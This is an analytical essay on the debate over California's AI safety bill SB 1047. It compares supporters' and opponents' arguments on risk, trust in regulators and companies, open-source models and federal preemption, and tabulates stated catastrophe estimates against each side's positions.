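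*Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which SAG-AFTRA cited pornographic deepfakes of performers and theft of their likenesses, and told policymakers they had "a responsibility to step in". The union evidently did not expect the industry to police itself, but it gave no view in the quoted passages on how likely a catastrophe was. The sponsors' press release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists several other unions as supporters, including the Iron Workers and the food workers' union UFCW, but does not give their reasons. In the same release, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said that most voters "don't trust companies to prioritize safety on their own".

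### Wiener's argument about voluntary promises

Wiener explained his reasoning most fully on 11 August, in reply to a critical letter from a member of Congress. The largest AI companies had promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, wrote that the bill's main purpose was to make them do what they had "repeatedly committed to perform". He argued that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise, and repeated this after the veto.

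This puts opponents in a difficult position, because turning a company's promise into law seems to burden mainly companies that don't intend to keep it, and they are the reason to pass the law. Saunders and Kokotajlo made the same argument about OpenAI, saying its opposition raised questions about how firm its commitments were.

The argument is good, but it overlooks a legal risk. A company can break a voluntary promise without going to court, whereas under the bill a judge might decide after a disaster that a careful company's tests had fallen short of reasonable care. So a company that fully intended to run the tests, and didn't think badly of the Attorney General, could still have an honest reason to keep them voluntary, which is to avoid being sued.

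Wiener set aside what he called "Terminator" risks and wrote that the bill dealt with tangible threats, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid. His argument required readers to doubt that the companies' promises were enough, but not to accept a high chance of human extinction.

### Whether the state could do the job

Opponents who distrusted the state could mean that its officials would be incompetent, or that they would misuse their power or end up serving the industry. They could also prefer federal regulation. The letters often don't separate these objections, but a skilled and honest state regulator would address only the first two.

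OpenAI (2024) expressed the most direct doubt about competence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter to Wiener on 21 August that federal bodies had "the resources and knowledge" to deal with biological, chemical and nuclear risks from AI. He named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the new U.S. AI Safety Institute inside it; the National Security Council; and the intelligence agencies. He argued that if states started hiring from the same small pool of experts, every agency would have fewer of them.

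Kwon's worry is reasonable, since a state law office might well misread a company's tests for biological weapons risks, and California has no intelligence service to consult. But the bill required less of the state than Kwon's letter implies. Companies would have written the tests and hired the auditors, and the Attorney General's main task would have been to judge whether a company had been careless. State officials make such judgments in other technical fields, usually with hired experts.

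Zoe Lofgren's objection looks similar, but it concerns the tools for regulating AI rather than California's officials. Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, was her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and wrote that the bill would hold companies to tests and guidance that did not yet exist. A federal agency would have had the same problem. Wiener replied that NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never pass anything.

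Nancy Pelosi's statement is the best-known opinion on the bill from Congress. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". She accepted the good faith of the people who wrote it but doubted their competence, and she did not say that the people who would enforce it were unfit. She also said she wanted California to lead on AI. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce then cited her in their own letters, so her opinion reached Sacramento several times.

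### Capture and overreach

Opponents said the bill invited both regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and overreach, in which it uses its powers beyond their purpose. A regulator could do both by being lenient with Google and harsh with everyone else.

Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* contains the bluntest statements. The group Freedom with AI described the bill as a "play for regulatory capture by the big corps". Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned that developers of open models would have to throw themselves "on the mercy of regulators", who would decide which harms were unreasonable. Askonas was openly expressing distrust of officials, and both he and Freedom with AI were speaking mainly for open-source development.

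Early versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The Chamber of Progress page quotes an example from policy writer Dean Ball in which an attacker asks a chatbot to polish an email, then uses the email to steal passwords from a wastewater plant, and prosecutors investigate the chatbot's developer for perjury. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a developer who had certified the model honestly should not have been convicted. But Ball feared the investigation itself, and how realistic that seems depends almost entirely on what one expects of prosecutors. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August.

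Some free-market groups distrusted regulation no matter who ran it. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, joined R Street, TechFreedom and others in asking for a veto. They complained that a European Union official had welcomed SB 1047 as bringing California closer to Europe. They wrote that Europe's rules had prevented a "vibrant technology sector" and that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act. The four professors had called the bill less restrictive than European law. Both claims can be true, because the EU's rules covered much smaller models and a few of California's duties were stricter.

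In August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* objected to the Frontier Model Division as a "totally new regulatory body". The Division was no longer in the bill when the Chamber of Commerce coalition asked Newsom for a veto. Surprisingly, the coalition's letter does not mention the Attorney General or the Board of Frontier Models. It objects to liability, customer checks by computing companies, shutdown duties and unclear definitions.

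Some of those attacks misdescribed the bill. The final text penalised companies for breaking their duties, most of which required only reasonable care, but the coalition compared developers to engine makers whom the law would hold "automatically liable" for any dangerous car built around their engine. It also told Newsom that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns, which was true only if the campaign hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

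The complaint about vague wording is harder to classify. People who distrust officials have an obvious reason to want clear rules, but so do people who trust the current ones, because California elects its Attorney General and the next one may be different. The coalition's letter therefore fits the trust explanation but gives it little support.

On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) publicly accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of dishonesty in what they had been telling founders in letters, podcasts and a website. He told Fortune a few days later that he had not realised "how toxic the division is". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied politely on 2 August. It called Wiener's aim of protecting Californians "a laudable goal", but said the bill would miss that goal while putting "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the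 industry's way.

Under the weighing rule in the first section, the firm thought the bill would remove little risk and impose a heavy burden. Other companies focused on the burden. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and a letter in which Y Combinator and more than 130 founders criticized the bill's "vague language".

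Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in the House, warned the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, about regulatory capture in a letter of 19 August (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Supporters had repeatedly said that only a few large companies would have to comply. The two representatives saw a "real danger" in that, because those companies could influence the regulator "to protect their power". The same distrust of large companies had led Economic Security California Action to sponsor the bill.

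The bill's supporters also took the risk of a biased regulator seriously. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee gave the Frontier Model Division more power and put a five-member board above it, with one seat for the AI industry. Committee staff said the board was meant to keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

### Washington instead of Sacramento

Almost every major opponent argued that AI was a matter for the federal government. Kwon wrote that national security was a federal responsibility and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would duplicate federal work. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that if California discouraged companies from publishing a dangerous model, somebody could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it.

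Wiener's standard reply, that the law would cover anyone doing business in California, answers only part of this. The law would have covered Meta wherever it trained its models, but not a foreign laboratory with no customers in the state. But very few organisations could spend $100 million on training and also forgo business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

Supporters mostly answered that Congress would not act. Wiener wrote that, apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". The professors called Congress gridlocked and noted that the Supreme Court had just weakened federal agencies by ending Chevron deference, under which judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, Gandhi found it surprising that members of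 a body "mired in gridlock" should get in the way of a state. The California Chamber of Commerce insisted that the federal government was acting, citing NIST's new draft guidance. That guidance was voluntary, so the two sides disagreed partly over whether voluntary guidance counts as action.

People may prefer federal regulation because they distrust California's government, because they think national problems belong to the federal government, or because they hope no regulation will pass. It helps to look at what else they were willing to leave to the states. Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had fought to stop Congress from overriding California's privacy laws and stricter clean-air rules, so they clearly had no general distrust of the state. OpenAI was happy for states to regulate deepfakes and biased hiring software, but this is weaker evidence that it trusted them, because such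 rules would have affected its business much less than SB 1047.

The federal argument also seems to have been secondary for Lofgren, whose main reason for opposing the bill was probably the need for empirical evidence. She didn't make the federal argument in her letter of 7 August, but did twelve days later in her letter with Eshoo. After the veto, she put the need for empirical evidence first and added that she "also" thought the issue a federal one (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, treated the federal argument as sincere. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, it wrote to the members who had asked for the veto and urged them to pass national versions of the parts of the bill they had praised.

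### Danger, institution or drafting

An opponent of the bill could dispute whether the danger was real, whether the state was the right institution to deal with it, or whether the bill's wording would work. The main participants' letters compare as follows.

| Writer | On the danger | On who should be in charge | On the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Probable enough to require testing | The state, because companies need outside checks and Congress is stuck | A bare minimum |
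| Saunders and Kokotajlo | Foreseeable risk of catastrophe | The state, because OpenAI has lost their trust | Good, though they disliked some changes Anthropic asked for |
| Wiener | Tangible and well documented | The state, because promises are unenforceable | Narrow and flexible |
| OpenAI | Accepted | Federal agencies | Hardly discussed |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Not imminent | The federal government first | Vague, with too much liability |
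| Lofgren and Eshoo | Speculative | Congress, partly because large firms could sway a state regulator | Rests on immature tests and would hurt open models |

The eight California Democrats who wrote to Newsom on 15 August, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, belong near the bottom row. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them saying it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do". According to Lofgren and Eshoo, the eight also wanted federal rules on the physical materials for weapons instead of rules on models.

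The last two rows are a problem for the trust explanation. Lofgren wrote in her first letter that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and she wanted legislators to work on misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes instead. The Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". Thinking the risk was low would have given both reason enough to oppose SB 1047, whatever they thought of the Attorney General.

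The supporters' rows don't settle much either. All three letters affirm the danger and distrust the companies, so they are what both explanations predict.

That leaves OpenAI and its two former employees, who agreed that advanced AI could be very dangerous and disagreed about whom to rely on. Saunders and Kokotajlo even quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the worst case could be "lights out for all of us". This is the pair that trust explains best. Wiener complained, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to who would enforce the safety plans and hardly at all to what would be in them. (Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged the bill was workable, and nothing in the letter does.)

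But OpenAI had money at stake, and a company that wanted no binding rules could have sent the same letter. Altman's earlier testimony is some evidence that OpenAI was open to such rules. In May 2023, before the bill existed, he recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government license advanced models, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. However, none of the three bills in Congress that Kwon's letter said OpenAI had endorsed would have required it to test a model before releasing it. One backed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, one widened access to computing for research, and one funded AI education.

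## The open-source objection and the replies to it

Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download feared that SB 1047 would hold them responsible for copies they no longer controlled, and that their safest response would be to stop publishing. This objection would have applied even if California's regulators were honest and expert. Once people have copied the weights of Meta's Llama models, Meta can't recall them, monitor their use or stop anyone from altering them. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its models on computers it controls and customers use them over the internet, so it can close the account of a customer who misuses a model, and change or switch off a model that turns out to be dangerous.

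Altering a published model also takes little computing time compared with training it. Jeremy Howard runs the research lab Answer.AI and helped invent the method of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) gave the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose output described reports of detention camps for Uyghurs as "a complete lie". Outside developers fine-tuned it in about 0.03% of the original training time. The new version's output stated that China had detained an estimated one million or more people. Howard's readers would probably welcome that change, but the same method can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. At the same ratio, altering a $100 million model would cost about $30,000.

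### Which duties followed the copies

The final bill limited some of a developer's duties to copies the developer controlled, but not others. In the text from the California Legislature, the main duties divide like this:

| Duty | Altered copies it reached |
|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft and tampering | Only those the developer controlled |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Only those the developer controlled |
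| Report safety incidents | Only those the developer controlled |
| Take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm | All derivatives |
| Make harms traceable to the model, as far as reasonably possible | All derivatives |
| Withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | All derivatives |

The duties in the last three rows caused the serious worry. Before releasing a model, a publisher would have had to consider what strangers might do to it and take reasonable care to prevent the worst outcomes. The publisher would not have had to track down copies after release.

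Fine-tuning made this harder to judge. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power on fine-tuning would have become the responsible developer of the new model. Below those thresholds, supporters generally assumed that the original developer stayed responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, for example, treats a fine-tuned copy as a derivative until it passes the computing threshold. On that reading, Meta would have been responsible for the $30,000 alteration. The literal definition left out such cheap copies, but that would have given Meta little protection, because a court could still have asked whether the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

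The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, on top of the civil penalties. A publisher could not have used its licence to pass this liability to whoever downloaded the model, because the bill would have voided contract terms that made accepting it a condition of access.

### Fei-Fei Li and the "kill switch"

The most widely cited version of the objection came from an article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, which members of Congress quoted. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) warned that the required kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared somebody might delete it.

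Wiener (2024) had answered this objection on 20 May, eleven weeks before Li's essay. He wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released the weights. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch.

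Li's objection had some basis in the bill's drafting. In the committee's June summary, a full shutdown covered "a covered model", with no mention of who controlled it, and only the line on derivatives was limited to those the developer controlled. The final text applied that limit to both, so developers would not have needed an "off switch" for other people's copies. While the bill was before Newsom, the law professor Mark Lemley still said, in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, that open-source companies could not ensure that such a switch would work.

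Li also objected that the original developer would be liable when someone else misused a model, and that "budding coders" could not predict every use. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, replied that developers only had to take reasonable precautions against a few very serious harms. He did not mention the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs, which budding coders would not reach.

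Her argument about universities is better. Computer science students learn by taking open-weight models apart, and Li feared that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Students would have had no duties under the bill, so it would harm them only if the companies that supply the models stopped publishing them. The exemption for small developers did not prevent that. Li also pointed out that a university could cross the threshold if the government ever paid for much larger academic models. That was possible, but a university with $100 million to spend on one model could probably afford to test it.

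Academic researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California made a similar case in a joint statement. According to the California Chamber of Commerce, which was campaigning against the bill, they said the bill would harm research by discouraging companies from releasing open models. They also thought the exceptions for open-weight models would not protect those models for long. In addition, they called AI risk forecasting "unscientific" and the bill's benefits "hypothetical". Anyone who agrees with those criticisms has reason to oppose the bill, whatever they think of open-source developers.

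### Whether a model can be safe or unsafe

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of an online AI school, argued that the state should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (Ng, 2024) compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs that used their motors, they would close down or build motors too weak to be useful. He credited the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

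Howard used the same idea to propose amending the bill so that it covered only deploying a model, not releasing it. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code, while deploying it means running it as part of a working system. He argued that a model harms nobody until someone runs it. The operator of a deployed system can test how it behaves, filter its inputs and outputs, and put a person in charge of important decisions, but someone who only publishes a model can't do any of this for the people who download it.

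This is a technical argument, and someone who accepts it may trust the Attorney General completely. It works well for a bank that uses a model to assess loans, since regulators can find the bank and the bank wants to obey the law. It works much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Someone who uses a downloaded model to help make a nerve agent is also deploying it, but does so in private and is already committing a serious crime, so a new rule on deployment is unlikely to stop them. The model's publisher may be the last person involved who obeys the law, and Howard conceded that regulation of this kind "can't actually control what people do".

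The motor comparison holds only if future models help attackers about as much as motors do. Governments control the supply of explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them. An advanced model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon would be more like those than like a motor. Ng's conclusion depends on an estimate of how dangerous future models will be, even though he presented it as a point about what kind of thing a model is.

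Ng also wrote that there was "no known defense" against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. He meant that no publisher could meet the bill's demands. But if nobody can keep the safeguards in place, that is also a reason not to publish a model that needs them. Ng partly answered this by pointing out that people regularly trick closed models into giving harmful answers too. However, the company running a closed model can fix the model for everyone once it learns of the trick.

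Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat on the House science committee, acknowledged in her letter of 7 August, published by the committee's Democrats, that the dangers of open models might justify the bill's precautions. "But current evidence suggests otherwise," she wrote. She cited a July report by the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised monitoring open-weight models for new risks but not restricting them for the time being. SB 1047 would not have restricted any model then available either, so Lofgren and Wiener disagreed about whether to impose duties on the next generation of models before evidence of danger appeared.

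### Whom to trust with powerful models

Open-source advocates made a separate argument based directly on trust. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, told the bill's authors in April that open development let more experts find and fix safety problems, and that leaving AI to a few large companies would create "single points of failure". In June he added that outside researchers need the weights to study a model properly, and that defenders could use large open models against attackers.

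Open-source software has a good record of getting flaws fixed, but the comparison is weaker for AI. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an ordinary program, the developers publish a repair, and users install it because they want to be safe. Volunteers can repair an AI model too, but someone who wants the dangerous version can keep it. The repair protects people who run the model but does little for people whom an attacker targets with the unrepaired version. Open research may still help in other ways, such as by showing companies how to improve the next model.

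Howard's warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on this comparison. He argued that if fear of lawsuits stopped companies from publishing their best models, only large technology companies would have such models, and everyone else would have to rent access on those companies' terms. He thought Americans who wanted full access would turn to Chinese models, which were already among the best open ones.

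Ng distrusted both the proposed regulator and the large companies. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) discussed an earlier draft that still contained the Frontier Model Division and its five-member board. He called the board "a great target for lobbying and regulatory capture". He wrote that companies that wanted to hold back open source could press the board for costly rules, and that open-source teams with no income could not hire lobbyists, auditors and lawyers. He also feared that a prosecutor might persuade a future jury that precautions which seemed sensible at the time had been unreasonable.

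This argument fits the trust explanation better than the opponents' other arguments. Howard and Ng expected scattered developers to use powerful models well, and feared what a few companies would do with sole control of them. The bill's sponsor, Economic Security California Action, feared the same companies but wanted the state to restrain them and pay for public computing, while Howard and Ng wanted everyone to have the models.

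Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagreed with them about the bill and signed a letter asking for a veto. In *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. The list of signatures had 228 entries by mid-September, at least four of them repeats. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. The short letter doesn't mention monopolies, but some signers did in their comments. Shivani Mitra, chief executive of Nous Research, called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies".

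Meta's part in the open-source campaign makes that charge awkward. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and "increase reliance on proprietary systems". The two companies may have been right about the bill, but they are among the largest technology companies in the world and had an obvious interest in presenting their case as a defence of small developers. The AI Alliance later made much the same complaint about New York's RAISE Act, objecting to liability for uses that developers cannot control. This suggests its objection did not depend on who held office in California.

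### What the exemptions left unanswered

Wiener mainly replied that the bill left almost everyone in open source alone. "No garage startups or teenagers tinkering with open model weights" would have had to do anything, he wrote. The only duties fell on whoever trained the original model, and only if that model was more powerful than any then in existence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he also cited the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the amendments about copies "controlled by the developer" as changes that answered open-source concerns.

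Opponents doubted that the exemptions would last. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open-source software and models, predicted in a letter to Wiener on 8 August that start-ups and universities would soon pass the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. They were probably right, since computing keeps getting cheaper, but the $100 million cost threshold, which regulators could not lower, would still have exempted anyone who spent less.

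The exemptions did not address concerns about the supply of models, however. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia, wrote beside his signature on the veto letter that open-source developers were "reliant on pre trained LLMs put out by big orgs". He thought the bill would make publishing those models "far too risky". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had the same worry. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) argued that a bill aimed at the largest companies could suppress the open models on which researchers and small businesses rely. Telling a start-up that it had no legal duties under the bill therefore did not answer its concern, which was about the duties of companies such as Meta.

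Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model. It runs the usual tests, finds nothing alarming and publishes the weights. A year later, someone finds a way to fine-tune the model to give competent help with attacks on power grids, and one such attack causes $2 billion of damage. If the company had kept the model on its own computers, it could have withdrawn it when the new method became known, but it cannot recall published weights. The Attorney General could seek up to $20 million in penalties for a first violation, plus damages, and the case would largely depend on whether the company should have seen the danger before publishing.

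The company might well win, since the bill required reasonable care, not perfect foresight. But a company that gives a model away earns little from it directly, so even a small chance of a very large judgment could persuade it to keep its next model private. The industry coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) on 23 August, after Wiener's largest amendments, still said that the liability would end the open-sourcing of large models. That was an overstatement, because a publisher whose tests found no serious danger could still have released its model. But the legal risk would probably have weighed more heavily on open publishers than on closed ones.

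Wiener replied that much of this risk already existed. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, so people could already sue the company in the example. He argued that the bill would clarify the company's duties. He was right, and opponents often wrote as if developers had no liability without SB 1047. But the bill would also have given the Attorney General a written safety plan to hold the company to and an explicit duty covering derivatives.

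Wiener was less direct about what would happen if the tests did find a dangerous ability. His open letter told developers to install "reasonable safeguards" before releasing such a model. Howard answered that a company can build safeguards into a system it runs, but not into a bare model. If he was right, an open-weight developer could not publish a model found to have a dangerous ability. Many supporters would have accepted this, and some wanted it. Wiener could have defended it too, but it is hard to reconcile with his assurance that the bill treated open developers at least as well as closed ones.

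### Open-source advocates who did not reject the bill

Some organisations that strongly supported open development were willing to accept a law like SB 1047. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised CalCompute. They agreed with Howard that nobody can guarantee how people will use a general tool, and compared the bill's duties to asking the maker of a word processor to prevent ransom notes, but they asked for amendments rather than the bill's defeat.

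Mozilla and its partners wanted clearer legal standards, a broader definition of open source, and a rule that the Frontier Model Division consult universities, civil society, businesses and open-source developers whenever it updated the thresholds. Ng expected lobbyists to gain control of the division, but Mozilla and its partners thought a well-written law could keep it in check. They trusted open developers about as much as Ng did but had more faith in regulation. Still, they said the bill needed "significant changes" to its basic structure.

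Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune in July that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions. But he complained that the bill's drafters misunderstood how people build AI. They seemed to assume that only large companies trained large models to put in their own products, when public or charitable organisations might train them too.

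Lawrence Lessig backed the bill in a letter he signed with Bengio, Hinton and Russell. He founded Creative Commons, whose licences let people share their work freely, so it was hard to dismiss him as hostile to openness. His support counts against any claim that a commitment to openness led people to oppose SB 1047. It is weaker evidence about trust in open-source AI developers, because someone can want writers and musicians to share freely and still doubt that publishing every model's weights is wise.

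## Stated risk estimates compared with positions on the bill

If people divided over SB 1047 mainly by whom they trusted, their views on how dangerous AI was should be a poor predictor of which side they took. The letters are weak evidence on this, because people who write to a politician about a bill rarely describe the danger in a way that undermines their request.

A fairer test is to compare what people said about catastrophe on other occasions, preferably before the bill existed, with the position they had taken on the bill by September 2024.

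### The 2023 statement on extinction

Many of the people involved in the debate over SB 1047 had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) is dated 30 May, eight months before Wiener introduced the bill, so nobody signed with it in mind.

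IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Several of Altman's senior colleagues and two co-founders of xAI also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta did not.

A signature is only a rough measure of concern, because the statement gives no probability and recommends no law. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have signed it sincerely. Hassabis may be an example. When an interviewer asked him for a figure in February 2024, he would say only that it was above zero.

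A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. In the comparison below, "high concern" means signing the statement or giving an estimate of at least 10%, twice the survey's median.

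### Thirteen cases

The table lists people and organisations that had a documented position on SB 1047 and had made a statement about catastrophe between January 2023 and September 2024, outside the argument over the bill. The exceptions are the last two rows, which cover supporters who explained their concerns about AI but gave no view on how likely a catastrophe was.

Elon Musk gave the bill its best-known endorsement. On 26 August 2024 he posted that supporting it was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass it. Fortune (2024) reported that he cited the risk to the public and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. In March 2024 he had agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%.

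Bengio repeated his support in his essay *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), answering Fei-Fei Li by calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step". The positions of Hendrycks and LeCun come from Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024).

A case fits the risk explanation if a person or organisation with high concern about AI risk supported the bill, or one with low concern opposed it. It fits the trust explanation if what they said about companies or regulators favours the position they took.

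| Who | Stated view of catastrophe | Position on the bill | Risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (interview with METR, June 2024) | For (professors' letter, August 2024) | Fits | Fits |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% (ABC News, July 2023) | For (professors' letter, August 2024) | Fits | Fits |
| Stuart Russell | Signed the extinction statement (May 2023) | For (professors' letter, August 2024) | Fits | Fits |
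| Dan Hendrycks | Signed the extinction statement (May 2023) | For (Goldman, July 2024) | Fits | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% (Fast Company, July 2023) | For (employees' letter, September 2024) | Fits | Fits |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% (TechRadar, April 2024) | Against (Goldman, July 2024) | Fits | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement (May 2023) | Against (letter to Wiener, August 2024) | Misses | Fits |
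| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement (May 2023) | Against (letter, summer 2024) | Misses | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement (May 2023) | Cautiously for (Fortune, August 2024) | Fits | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk, 10–20% (March 2024) | For (Musk's post, August 2024) | Fits | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Marc Andreessen, 0% (New Yorker, March 2024) | Against (letter to Wiener, August 2024) | Fits | Unclear |
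| SAG-AFTRA | None; wrote about deepfakes and stolen likenesses | For (letter to Newsom, 2024) | No score | Fits |
| Economic Security California Action | None; wrote about market power (April 2024) | For (sponsor, 2024) | No score | Fits |

Several prominent people are missing from the table. Andrew Ng opposed the bill, and his best-known remark compares fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He made it in 2015, years before models like GPT-4 existed. Fei-Fei Li's essay against the bill gave no estimate. The table also includes no politicians. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna gave no estimate, and Wiener and Lofgren discussed the danger while arguing about the bill. The table therefore can't show whether risk estimates predicted the positions of politicians, who decided whether the bill became law.

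The National Organization for Women, SEIU California and the Iron Workers are missing because the lists of supporters don't give their reasons.

### Researchers fit the risk explanation and companies do not

All six researchers took the position on the bill that their stated views of AI risk would predict. The five with high concern supported it, and LeCun, who thought an asteroid was more likely than AI to wipe out humanity, opposed it. Three of the five companies and investors also fit this pattern, bringing the total to 9 of 11, or 82%.

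The match between stated risk estimates and positions on the bill for all six researchers is not decisive, because only one of them opposed it. If the six positions were assigned at random, the single opponent would be LeCun one time in six. Adding Ng would make seven researchers, with the two who are unconcerned also being the only two opponents. There are 21 ways to pick two opponents from seven people, so this pattern would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This is respectable evidence for the risk explanation, but it comes from a very small, hand-picked group.

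The supporters were also closely connected. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the same letter for the bill, and all three had signed the 2023 statement. Hendrycks ran the organisation that published that statement, and its lobbying arm sponsored the bill. The four are therefore closer to a single case than to four independent ones. Goldman quotes Garry Tan of Y Combinator making a similar point dismissively. Tan replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to existential risk.

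The pattern looks different among companies, where leaders' stated concern did little to predict positions on the bill. The heads of four AI developers had expressed high concern, but two of those developers supported the bill and two opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz is the third company whose position matched its stated view of the risk, but its investments gave it an equally good reason to oppose the bill.

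Anthropic's place among the supporters is also debatable. Amodei said on a podcast in June 2024 that it was too early for this kind of regulation. Goldman reports that he wanted the industry to agree first on a "responsible scaling policy", a company's own plan for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. If Anthropic were scored by its position in June, before Wiener's August amendments, it would no longer count as a fit, leaving two fits among the five companies and 8 of 11 overall.

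*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) described opinion on the bill at the time as "roughly split" among large corporations, leading researchers and politicians. The table suggests that these splits had different causes, since a researcher's view of the danger would have helped predict their position on the bill, while a chief executive's would not.

That goes against the claim about trust, at least for researchers. Their estimates ranged from Hinton's 10–20% to LeCun's less than one in ten thousand. Under the weighing rule in the first section, trust can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in risk, but it would have to be very strong to outweigh a thousandfold one.

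### Counting the cases for trust

Seven of the 13 cases fit the trust explanation, none contradicts it, and six are unclear. But almost everyone who explained whom they trusted did so while arguing for or against the bill, so the trust column includes statements made in those arguments, which the risk column excludes.

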